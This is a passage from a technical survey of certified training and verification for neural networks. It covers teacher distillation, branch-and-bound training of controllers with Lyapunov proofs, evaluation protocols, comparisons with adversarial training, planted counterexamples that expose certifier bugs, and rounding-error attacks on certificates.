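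De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the teacher's and student's features, which are the values entering the last linear layer. For each feature, it mixes the student's value at the attack's point with the student's IBP limits, using the same α as CC-IBP. It then adds to the CC-IBP loss a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the teacher's value on the clean image and the farther end of the mixed interval. Suppose the student's value at the attack's point is 1, its IBP limits are 0 and 2, and α is 0.25. The mixed interval is then 0.75 to 1.25. If the teacher's value is 0.5, the farther end is 1.25, and the squared distance is 0.75² ≈ 0.56.

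Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the networks' class probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, uses the loss

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α · L(IBP).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The loss is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label in the attack term. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers that term, but with the teacher's probabilities the term is lowest at a finite margin. If there are two classes and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 90%, that margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to optimise.

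The next table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are De Palma's averages over six runs. The last two are from Melis and colleagues, who trained both methods with the same teachers, settings and certifier:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP, no teacher | 79.83 / 63.51 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 41.31 / 26.45 |
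| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| CC-Dist, retrained by Melis and colleagues | 81.04 / 59.80 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 43.79 / 23.57 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.20 | 53.49 / 35.60 | 41.38 / 27.68 |

De Palma's comparison is good evidence that a teacher helps. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, clean and certified accuracy both rose by more than the variation between runs. The same was true on a reduced version of ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose by 2.2 points and certified accuracy by 0.6. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy was clear.

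The comparison between CC-Dist and AD-CERT is harder to judge because it depends on whose CC-Dist networks are used. Melis and colleagues' CC-Dist networks have nearly the same clean accuracy as De Palma's, but their certified accuracy is more than four points lower at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues trained them with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning and another teacher might narrow the gap. The 5.4-point advantage for AD-CERT in their abstract comes from this comparison. Against the best results in De Palma's own paper, AD-CERT's best networks lead by only 0.3 to 0.5 points in certified accuracy and are 1.4 to 3.7 points behind in clean accuracy. At 2/255, for example, CC-Dist reaches 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy, compared with 79.21% and 65.08% for AD-CERT.

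AD-CERT's gain over MTL-IBP is also modest. Its best networks certify between 0.4 and 0.7 points more than CTBENCH's MTL-IBP networks on these three tests. Their clean accuracy is four points higher on TinyImageNet, about the same at 2/255, and 0.6 points lower at 8/255. The certifiers were different, which could explain part of these gaps. When Melis and colleagues trained each method three times at 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.78 ± 0.15% for AD-CERT and 35.05 ± 0.90% for MTL-IBP.

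Distillation adds little work per training step, since the teacher processes each clean image only once. Training the teacher takes more work, but one teacher can be reused for many students. The teacher's robustness matters somewhat. At 8/255, using an ordinarily trained teacher lowered AD-CERT's certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%.

### An order of work

These methods share most of their training procedure, so a practical sequence applies to any of them:

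1. **Choose the final certifier and its time limit.** The best α depends on them, because a stronger certifier can prove networks trained with a smaller α.
2. **Set aside some training images for tuning.** De Palma and colleagues held out the last 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set in one experiment. For their main results they tuned on the evaluation images, which they describe as apparently standard practice, so published scores may be slightly too high.
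3. **Warm up.** CTBENCH trains for one epoch at ε = 0, starting from weights scaled to keep the IBP intervals from growing too quickly. AdvIBP trains on clean images and then on attacked ones before it adds any IBP loss.
4. **Raise ε gradually.** At the full ε, an untrained network's IBP bounds are so loose that training can become unstable. Melis and colleagues raise ε over 80 of 160 epochs for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and over 120 of 240 at 8/255. They lower the learning rate only after ε has reached its target.
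5. **Keep the attack short.** They use eight PGD steps at 2/255, in a region twice as wide, and a single step at 8/255. With M steps, a batch takes about M + 2 times as long as in ordinary training, so eight steps take ten times as long and one step takes three.
6. **Tune α on the held-out images.** De Palma and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.03 at 2/255 and from 0.3 to 0.7 at 8/255. They compared the sum of the clean loss and the worst loss estimated by branch and bound. The training loss itself is no guide, because changing α changes its meaning.
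7. **Certify the test images once.** Melis and colleagues first discard misclassified images and then run an attack. If it fails, they try IBP, two linear-bound methods and finally branch and bound, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

Certification can take longer than training. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took about seven hours on part of a graphics processor, and certification took three days. At 8/255, training took about four hours and certification about ten.

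A certifier-guided attack could find counterexamples for relatively few additional test images. For CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network at 8/255, attack accuracy is 36.02% and certified accuracy is 35.41%, so at most 61 of the 10,000 images could have a counterexample that the attacks missed. At 2/255, the limit is 328. These limits apply only to the finished network, and better counterexamples during training might still have produced a different one.

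## Splitting unverified regions while training

SABR, MTL-IBP and the other mixed losses limit the harm from loose IBP bounds by giving those bounds less weight or by computing them on a small part of the region. Certifiers can also split the region, and *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) does this during training. Its method, CT-BaB, covers the whole region with boxes, trains on a certified bound for each box, and keeps splitting the boxes it can't yet verify. PGD also runs inside these boxes, so the certifier's failures guide both the training and the attack.

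Refining a proof during training is an older idea. In *Art*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) criticize the usual practice of verifying a network only after training, and propose training networks that are correct by construction. They call this "abstraction refinement-guided training". Abstraction refinement starts with a coarse approximation and tightens it wherever a proof fails, for example by splitting an unverified box in two.

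### A controller and its Lyapunov function

Shi and colleagues tested CT-BaB on controllers for simulated machines, such as a pendulum that has to swing up and balance. A small neural network reads the pendulum's state (its angle and speed) and sets the torque 20 times a second. The aim is to prove that the pendulum will settle upright from every starting state in some region, which no number of simulated runs can prove.

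The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number resembling energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every time step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state).

With κ = 0.1, for example, V is at most 35% of its starting value after ten steps. It keeps shrinking towards zero, so the state must approach the target. Training adjusts V together with the controller. The formula for V makes it zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so only its decrease has to be proved.

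V has to fall only at states where it is below a threshold ρ. These states form the region of attraction, from which the machine provably reaches the target. The region can have a complicated shape, but the certifier needs a box, so Shi and colleagues place it inside a box B and require one of two things at every state in B:

- V is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the region of attraction, or
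- V falls by the required proportion and the next state is still in B.

They combine these into one number, the violation g, which is zero or less where the requirement holds. It corresponds to the margin with its sign reversed. A state with g above zero is a counterexample, and a box is verified if an upper bound on g across the box is zero or less.

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recommend the same formulation. They warn that requiring V to decrease throughout B before looking for the region of attraction is likely to fail even when a valid V exists.

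The first alternative lets training satisfy the requirement by shrinking the region of attraction to almost nothing. To prevent this, the training loss includes a penalty that applies whenever too few randomly chosen states have V below ρ.

### The training loop

CT-BaB works as follows:

1. Cut B into a coarse set of boxes. For a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, this gives 46,336 boxes.
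2. Take a batch of 30,000 boxes and compute an upper bound ḡ on the violation in each. CT-BaB uses IBP for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the rest.
3. Run PGD inside each box for ten steps, with a step length of a quarter of the box's size.
4. Change the controller and V to reduce the average loss over the boxes.
5. After the first 100 training steps, start cutting boxes that remain unverified. Cut each along the dimension that lowers the loss most, and put the parts into the training set in its place.
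6. When training ends, give all the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which checks them with the final weights and keeps splitting any that fail.

Apart from the penalty on the size of the region and a small constant that makes training aim slightly past zero, the loss for one box is

max(0, ḡ) + λ · max(0, g at PGD's point).

Unlike a stored counterexample, a box stays valid when the weights change, because the boxes always cover the whole region and CT-BaB recomputes a box's bound each time it trains on that box. It is also safe to give the boxes to the final certifier, α,β-CROWN, because it doesn't rely on any bound from training.

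### How splitting lowers the b that a proof needs

On the example network, consider a box that touches the edge x₁ = 1 and runs from l₂ to u₂ in the x₂ direction. The inputs to the two ReLUs can be as large as 1 + u₂ and 1 − l₂. IBP adds these two maxima, so its bound is b − 2 − (u₂ − l₂). The true minimum on the box is never below b − 2, so a taller box needs a larger b for no reason except IBP's error. Repeated quartering of the square gives:

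| Boxes | Height of each | b needed with IBP | b needed with linear bounds | Answer changes at x₁ = (IBP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.125 | 1.125 |

Raising b above 2 helps only with the proof, and it can make the network misclassify inputs outside the square. Suppose the training data include a clean input of the other class at (1.4, 0). The network classifies it correctly only if b is below 2.8. With one box or four, no value of b gives both an IBP proof and a correct answer there, but with 16 boxes, any b from 2.5 up to 2.8 does.

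CT-BaB would need fewer than 16 boxes. If the clean input has enough weight in the loss to hold b at 2.7, and training uses IBP alone, the bound on the whole square is −1.3, so the square has to be cut. A cut at x₁ = 0 proves the left half but leaves the bound on the right half at −1.3. A cut at x₂ = 0 leaves the bound on each half at −0.3, a smaller total violation, so CT-BaB makes that cut. Cutting each half again along x₂ gives four horizontal strips, each with a bound of 0.2, which proves the whole square.

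Horizontal strips were useless for finding counterexamples at b = 1.5, because every strip contained some. By b = 2.7, training has removed the real counterexamples and only IBP's error remains, which depends on the height of the boxes. A rule that always cuts the longest side would instead cut the two halves along x₁, since they are 2 wide and 1 high, and would leave two boxes at −0.3.

Trying every dimension takes extra bound calculations. Li and colleagues describe a shortcut that needs only the linear bound the certifier has already computed. It gives each dimension the score

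|coefficient of xᵢ in the bound| · (width of the box in dimension i)

and cuts the dimension with the highest score. The linear bound on the whole square is b − 2 − x₁, so the scores are 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. At b = 2.5 this is the right choice for linear bounds, since a cut along x₁ leaves one half unverified and a cut along x₂ leaves two. It would be the wrong choice for IBP. Li and colleagues say that they often prefer the shortcut to cutting the longest side, although it doesn't always help.

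### Comparison with counterexample-guided training

The usual way to train such controllers is CEGIS, a loop that adds each new counterexample to the training data. Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with a version of CEGIS that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. That version uses PGD to find states that violate the requirement, trains on them, and runs α,β-CROWN only after training. It also needs a starting point taken from a classical controller, whereas CT-BaB starts from random weights.

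The next table shows the five settings for which Shi and colleagues report both training and verification times. In "output feedback" settings, the controller doesn't see the true state, so a second network estimates it from sensor readings. The proof must also cover the errors in that estimate, which adds dimensions.

| System (dimensions) | Verification, CEGIS | Verification, CT-BaB, boxes not loaded | Verification, CT-BaB, boxes loaded | Training and verification, CEGIS / CT-BaB | Growth in region of attraction |
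|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 / 1.7 min | 2.1 times |
| Path tracking (2) | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 / 3.4 min | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, output feedback (4) | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 / 11.9 min | 2.0 times |
| Quadrotor (6) | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 1.24 / 1.51 h | 16 times |
| Quadrotor, output feedback (8) | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 9.02 / 2.8 h | 164 times |

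The last column compares the volume of states for which each method proved stability. CT-BaB proved a larger region in every row and, with the boxes loaded, verified it faster. A larger region should take longer to verify, so this is strong evidence that CT-BaB's controllers are easier to verify.

The large gains in volume correspond to much smaller gains in width. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume of another of the same shape is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, a 16-fold gain in volume means about 1.6 times the width. The proved regions also fill only a small part of the boxes that contain them, about 1% of the volume with state feedback and 0.1% with output feedback.

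CT-BaB makes verification faster, but longer training offsets part of the time saved. On the quadrotor with state feedback, training took 1.5 hours with CT-BaB and 8 minutes with CEGIS, so CT-BaB was slower overall. With output feedback, where the CEGIS controller took almost nine hours to verify, CT-BaB took less than a third of CEGIS's total time.

Training ended with some boxes still unverified. The state-feedback quadrotor's set had grown from 46,336 boxes to 29 million, and 4.4% of them, about 1.3 million, still needed splitting. With output feedback, 6.0% of 20 million boxes still needed splitting. α,β-CROWN eventually proved them all, after examining 154 million subproblems for state feedback and 2.7 billion for output feedback, compared with 12 for the pendulum in the first row.

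### How much each component contributed

Loading the training boxes into the verifier helped most on the hardest problem, the output-feedback quadrotor. α,β-CROWN took 0.8 hours when it started from the boxes, but had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the uncut region. On the state-feedback quadrotor, verification was about 27 times as fast as for the CEGIS controller even without loading the boxes, and loading them made it another three times as fast.

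These factors depend heavily on implementation details. The first version of the paper gave 11.5 minutes for the state-feedback quadrotor, with the same 16-fold gain in volume, while the current version gives 144 seconds without loading. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues still describe certified training as making verification 5 times faster on this task, which matches the older figure. The tutorial isn't an independent test, since Huan Zhang co-wrote both it and the paper.

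The choice of cuts was essential in the one experiment that isolated it. In the first version, Shi and colleagues trained a controller for the state-feedback quadrotor once with a fixed set of small boxes and once with boxes cut along their longest side, but they could not verify either controller. In both cases the region of attraction became very small. Giving more weight to the penalty against shrinking kept training from converging and left many real counterexamples.

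The certifier still verified most of the boxes in those two failed runs, because a box outside the region of attraction satisfies the requirement automatically. It verified a much smaller share of the boxes that might overlap the region. The proportion of boxes verified is therefore a poor measure of progress unless it excludes those that pass automatically.

The counterexamples probably contributed very little. Shi and colleagues set λ, the weight on the PGD term, to 0.0001. If the bound on the violation in a box is 0.5 and PGD finds a violation of 0.2, the counterexample contributes 0.00002 to a loss of 0.50002. The PGD term also doesn't cover any cases that the certified term misses. The violation at a real state can't exceed the certified bound, so the certified term is already positive whenever PGD finds a counterexample. Li and colleagues describe the counterexample loss as an additional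 empirical safeguard. They expect smaller boxes to make counterexamples easier to find, but they don't report measuring this effect.

CT-BaB is thus close to pure certified training. Its results show that a controller trained on certified bounds with well-chosen cuts is easier to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone, but not that counterexamples add anything to training on bounds. The comparison is also confounded because CT-BaB changed the starting weights and how the loss encourages a large region of attraction, and some of the gain in volume may come from those changes.

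### Why the method doesn't transfer directly to images

The controllers in these tests have two to eight input dimensions and only eight neurons in each hidden layer. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so splitting the range of one hardly tightens the bound. Testing every dimension to choose a split would also take far more work, because it means bounding 6,144 trial boxes for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 12 for the state-feedback quadrotor. The coefficient shortcut avoids these trials, but each split would still hardly tighten the bound.

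Memory would also be a problem. At four bytes per number, the quadrotor's 29 million boxes take up about 1.4 gigabytes. The same number of CIFAR-10 boxes would take up more than 700 gigabytes, and they would have to cover a separate perturbation region for every training image.

A less obvious obstacle is that image classifiers have to work on new inputs. A controller trains on the same region that needs the proof, so the training boxes are the ones the certifier has to check. An image classifier trains on perturbation regions around its training images, but certified accuracy is measured on regions around test images. Loading the training boxes into the certifier made the output-feedback quadrotor verifiable within the time limit, but it wouldn't help with an image classifier because those boxes don't cover the test regions.

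Splitting could still help train an image classifier if it reduced how far the network has to overshoot. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the network's internal activations instead of its inputs. On the example network, this would work better than splitting the square, because linear bounds with splits on neurons need only b = 2, while quartering the square approaches that value but never reaches it.

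Neuron splits are difficult to use in training because they depend on the weights. A box in input space stays fixed during training, but the set of inputs that turn a neuron on can change with every update. If the first hidden neuron's input changed from x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + 0.5x₂, the line between its two cases would rotate. The two cases would still cover the square, but the split might no longer be the best one, and if the neuron became stable, splitting on it would no longer help. A training set of neuron splits would have to be rebuilt regularly, separately for each image.

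## Checking whether accuracy and certified robustness both improved

Training can raise certified accuracy in two ways. It can remove counterexamples, or it can make an equally robust network easier to prove. A certified score alone doesn't separate them, and it can also rise because the older method was badly tuned or because the certifier has a bug. The following procedure is meant to catch each of these:

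1. Before training, choose the test images, the perturbation region, the certifier (including its version) and the time limit per image.
2. Give the old and new methods equal computing time, including tuning, attacks and any certifier runs during training. Tune both on images held out from the training set.
3. Train each method several times with different random seeds.
4. Put every test image in one of four groups: misclassified without any perturbation, counterexample found, proved robust, or unknown.
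5. Attack with methods that neither network met in training, and attack the proved images as well.
6. Compare the networks image by image.

Comparing methods at equal compute matters most for guided search, which can use days of certifier time. That time could instead have gone into training the older method for longer or tuning it more.

Testing with unfamiliar attacks matters because a network may learn to defeat only the attack it trains on. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM, the one-step attack, at ε = 8/255. About halfway through training, its accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly fell almost to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped. Testing with FGSM alone would have shown only the improvement and missed this failure, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

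The choice of certifier can reverse a ranking. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained published methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified the networks with linear bounds alone. Certified accuracy was 53.21% for IBP and 50.09% for MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with the IBP loss. The attack accuracies were 57.50% and 68.76%, so the unknown share was about 4 points for IBP and 19 for MTL-IBP. With branch and bound, the paper's best IBP network reached 55.99% certified accuracy and its best MTL-IBP network reached 64.54%.

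### A gain that comes entirely from unknown cases

Suppose a network gives these results on 1,000 test images before and after a new kind of training (the numbers are invented):

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without perturbation | 200 | 200 |
| Counterexample found | 150 | 150 |
| Proved robust | 450 | 550 |
| Unknown | 200 | 100 |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Attack accuracy | 65% | 65% |
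| Certified accuracy | 45% | 55% |

The new network has proofs for 100 more images, which is a real benefit to anyone who needs a guarantee.

The table doesn't show that the network has become more robust. The true share of robust images was between 45% and 65% before training and is between 55% and 65% after it, so it could have risen by as much as 20 points or fallen by as much as 10. We can be certain that true robustness on these images rose only if the new certified accuracy is higher than the old attack accuracy, and here 55% is below 65%.

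Two further tests on the old network can narrow this down. Suppose the 100 newly proved images were all unknown before. The first test reruns the certifier on them with a much longer time limit. If it proves all 100, the old network was already robust there and training only made the proofs faster. The second test searches the same regions harder, for example with an attack that searches neuron on/off patterns. If it finds counterexamples for 30 of the images, the old attack accuracy falls to 62%, and training removed real counterexamples from those 30 regions.

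Small gains are weaker evidence of improvement. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, one percentage point is only ten images, and a score of 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Testing both networks on the same images usually makes the comparison more precise, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

### Comparing fronts instead of single points

Papers usually report each method at a single setting of α or its equivalent. Kaulen and colleagues object that the ranking then depends on which trade-off between clean and certified accuracy each group chose, and on how well it tuned its other settings.

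They compare Pareto fronts instead. A network is on its method's front if no other setting of that method gives a network that is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. If a method gives three networks with clean and certified accuracies of 80/60, 78/63 and 77/62, the first two are on the front and the third isn't, because the second beats it on both measures.

To find the fronts, Kaulen and colleagues tuned all of each method's settings together, including the learning rate, the training schedule and the strength of the attack. They used Bayesian optimisation, with three runs of 100 trials for each method and dataset. They screened the trials with IBP and linear bounds, then certified the best networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. All the networks in the main comparison had the same seven-layer design, CNN7.

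They tabulate up to two networks from each front. The table below gives the one with the higher certified accuracy, as clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy in per cent. SABR is the method that computes IBP bounds on a small box around the attack's point:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
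| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

In CTBENCH, the earlier comparison under one set-up, MTL-IBP beat SABR on both clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. With the new tuning, SABR gives the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, so neither dominates. Another SABR network reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255. CROWN-IBP, an older method, gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy over its CTBENCH result at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in the older methods to gradually shifting from the clean loss to the certified loss, a practice that later work had dropped.

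At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and the differences are small. The paper describes IBP and CROWN-IBP as strongest where clean accuracy is high, but among the networks in the table, SABR has the highest clean accuracy (56.06%, with 34.26% certified) and IBP has the highest certified accuracy. Most of these gaps in certified accuracy are too small to interpret. When Kaulen and colleagues trained each method with three seeds, the standard deviation was up to 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant.

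Their objection to single points is convincing, but their own scores are probably too high because they followed the common practice of tuning on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of that loss.

The screening step may also have missed good networks. The correlation between the ranking by linear bounds and the final ranking averaged 0.76 across fronts, but it was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. The search could therefore have discarded networks that only branch and bound can certify, which a small α tends to produce.

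A smaller version of the protocol is often enough. Kaulen and colleagues found the same CIFAR-10 fronts when they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image. For SABR at 2/255, this reduced the total verification time from 1,585 to 227 hours, a factor of seven, although the paper describes the saving as more than tenfold. They also tried 20 values of α in MTL-IBP, leaving the other settings as published. The resulting front was competitive with the full search, which did better in places at 2/255. Someone testing a new method would learn much more from running the baseline with 20 values of α than with one.

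### Whether certified training helps against actual attacks

A network can have high certified accuracy for its type and still withstand fewer attacks than one from adversarial training. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with four certified methods. They measured attack accuracy with AutoAttack:

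| Dataset, ε | Adversarial training | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 49.4% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30.2% | 32.7% |

Adversarial training did better at the smaller CIFAR-10 radii and on TinyImageNet, where the gap in accuracy under attack reached 20 points. Certified training did better on MNIST and, narrowly, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where clean accuracy fell from 76% to 46%. When the region limited the straight-line distance instead of the change to each pixel, adversarial training did better on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 36/255, it reached 70.2%, compared with 55.3% for the best certified method.

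De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that unstable neurons cause the loss, because relaxations are loosest at those neurons. In their experiments, the number of unstable neurons and the gap between the methods both grew when the perturbation region was larger or the classes were closer together. They point out that they couldn't change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence is only correlational. All four certified methods also predate the mixed losses, so the results don't show how a loss that includes an attack would perform.

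De Palma, Durand and colleagues tested such a loss, Exp-IBP, and chose α for the highest attack accuracy instead of the highest certified accuracy. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy for CNN7 networks trained for 160 epochs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten steps, and N-FGSM is a one-step attack with added noise. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
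|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| Exp-IBP with N-FGSM | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At the larger radii on CIFAR-10, adding the IBP loss prevented most of the collapse seen in one-step training. IBP alone, which uses no attack, had the highest average at 16/255 and 24/255. Its lead over PGD-10 is within the variation between runs at 16/255 but clear at 24/255. Even so, its accuracy at 24/255 is only 16.7%, and a network that always gave the same answer would get 10%.

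On CIFAR-100, adversarial training was clearly better. De Palma and colleagues also had less success with a deeper network, PreActResNet18, whose IBP loss before training was more than ten billion times that of the shallower networks. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, certified methods still beat PGD-5 on that network, but the same settings did badly at 12/255. Choosing settings for attack accuracy also lowered clean accuracy considerably.

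The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Adversarial training is the better defence for small perturbations and harder datasets, while certified training can match or beat it when the network is shallow, the classes are few and the perturbations are large. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation size at which certified training overtakes adversarial training depends on the network. At 8/255, certified training was slightly ahead on the small residual network that De Bartolomeis and colleagues used, but on CNN7, PGD-10 was almost 11 points ahead of IBP. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported an advantage for IBP at that radius, also on fairly shallow networks with long training.

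A network can have high attack accuracy without being provably robust. At 8/255, the Exp-IBP networks with the highest attack accuracy had an IBP-certified accuracy of 0%. At 24/255, by contrast, the network trained with IBP alone had an attack accuracy of 16.73%, and IBP certified almost all of those images (16.56% of the total).

### Planting counterexamples to test the certifier

All of these comparisons assume that the certifier's proofs are correct. This is difficult to test, because when a certifier proves a hard case and no attack finds a counterexample, nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) solved the problem by training networks to have counterexamples at known places. Any certifier that reports a proof for a region containing one of these counterexamples must have a bug.

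Many certifiers run quick attacks first and start the proof procedure only if those attacks fail, so the counterexamples also have to be ones the attacks miss. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained each network on two losses. The first makes the network misclassify a chosen point near the edge of the perturbation region, but only slightly, because a large error would help gradient attacks find the point. The second is an adversarial training loss on the rest of the region. Each new round of adversarial training tended to undo earlier ones, so they trained on the perturbations from up to 300 recent epochs together. In tests on one network design, using only the latest perturbation produced no hidden counterexamples.

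They then attacked every region with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and kept only the counterexamples that both attacks missed. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. They measured distances on two networks, where the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a point that the network classified correctly, while ε was 0.2 or 0.5.

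Three of the certifiers proved false statements:

| Network with hidden counterexamples | Certifier | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 9 of 9 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | α,β-CROWN, splitting the input | 6 of 9 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 9 of 9 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | NeuralSAT, splitting the input | 3 of 9 |
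| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | Both, with either kind of split | 1 of 1 |
| Tanh activation | Marabou (2023 version) | 10 of 10 |
| Two vision transformers | Marabou (2023 version) | 19 of 20 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library for computing bounds. The library assumed that an average-pooling layer moves its window by exactly the window's width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed this. Agreement between two certifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers suspect its connection to an outside solver. The 2024 version made no false proofs but didn't support the transformers.

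The certifiers reported no false proofs on the standard ReLU networks, which had only fully connected layers or ordinary convolutions. But passing this test doesn't rule out a smaller bug. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added a bug to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that discarded a random share of the new subproblems in each round of branch and bound. The benchmark exposed the bug only when that share reached about 38 to 45%, depending on the network.

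The threshold is so high because each split produces two subproblems. If a share β of them disappears and none of the rest can be proved, the list grows by a factor of 2(1 − β) per round. At β = 0.3, the factor is 1.4, so the list keeps growing and the certifier runs out of time instead of reporting a false proof. The list tends to empty only when β approaches one half, or somewhat sooner if the certifier proves some of the subproblems.

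### Rounding errors

Rounding can invalidate a certifier's proofs even when the certifier has no bugs. After repair, the example network has b = 2 and a lowest margin of exactly 0, which counts as robust. The exact margin at the input (1, 0.1) is 2 − 1.1 − 0.9 = 0, but a computer that subtracts from left to right in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gets about −1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Because this computed margin is negative, the point is a counterexample on that computer, even though the proof is correct in exact arithmetic.

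Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed how to search for such cases systematically. Their attack moves from the clean input towards the nearest decision boundary and stops at the edge of the certified ball. It then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers, which PGD's much larger steps would skip. It found counterexamples inside the certified radius for more than 50% of inputs on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear MNIST classifier and up to 15% on an MNIST neural network.

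These rates count a perturbation as inside the ball if its computed length is no more than the radius. Under a stricter rule that also allows for rounding in that length, the rates were lower but still above zero. The attack works at the largest radius the certifier will accept for each image, where the margin is almost zero, so the rates don't mean that 15% of ordinary certificates are false. At a fixed ε, most certified images should have a larger margin, so rounding probably changes certified accuracy very little, though it matters more to someone who needs the guarantee to hold without exception.

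Subtracting a small constant from the radius is not a reliable fix, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues could still attack some certificates after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic that rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the exact value always lies between them.

### What a false proof does to a guided search

If the certifier wrongly verifies a region, a guided search will miss any counterexamples there, because it attacks only the regions that the certifier leaves unverified.

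For the example network with b = 1.5, two rounds of quartering leave four unverified boxes along the right-hand side of the square. If a bug removed one of them, the search would still find counterexamples in the other three. If it removed all four, the program would report that the square is robust without attacking it, although ordinary PGD from a random start usually finds a counterexample. A hidden counterexample like those in SoundnessBench may occupy only one small box, so a single false proof would make the search miss it.

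Because of this error, the counterexample never enters the training data and certified accuracy is too high. Attack accuracy is also too high if it comes from the same guided search. The unknown share falls, so the bug looks like an improvement.

This is why the final test should include ordinary attacks on the whole perturbation region, even for images the certifier has proved robust. A single counterexample for one of those images shows that its proof is wrong. Attacks can miss a planted counterexample, so a second certifier that shares no code with the first provides a further check on the most important images.

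### The sizes and perturbations that certification covers

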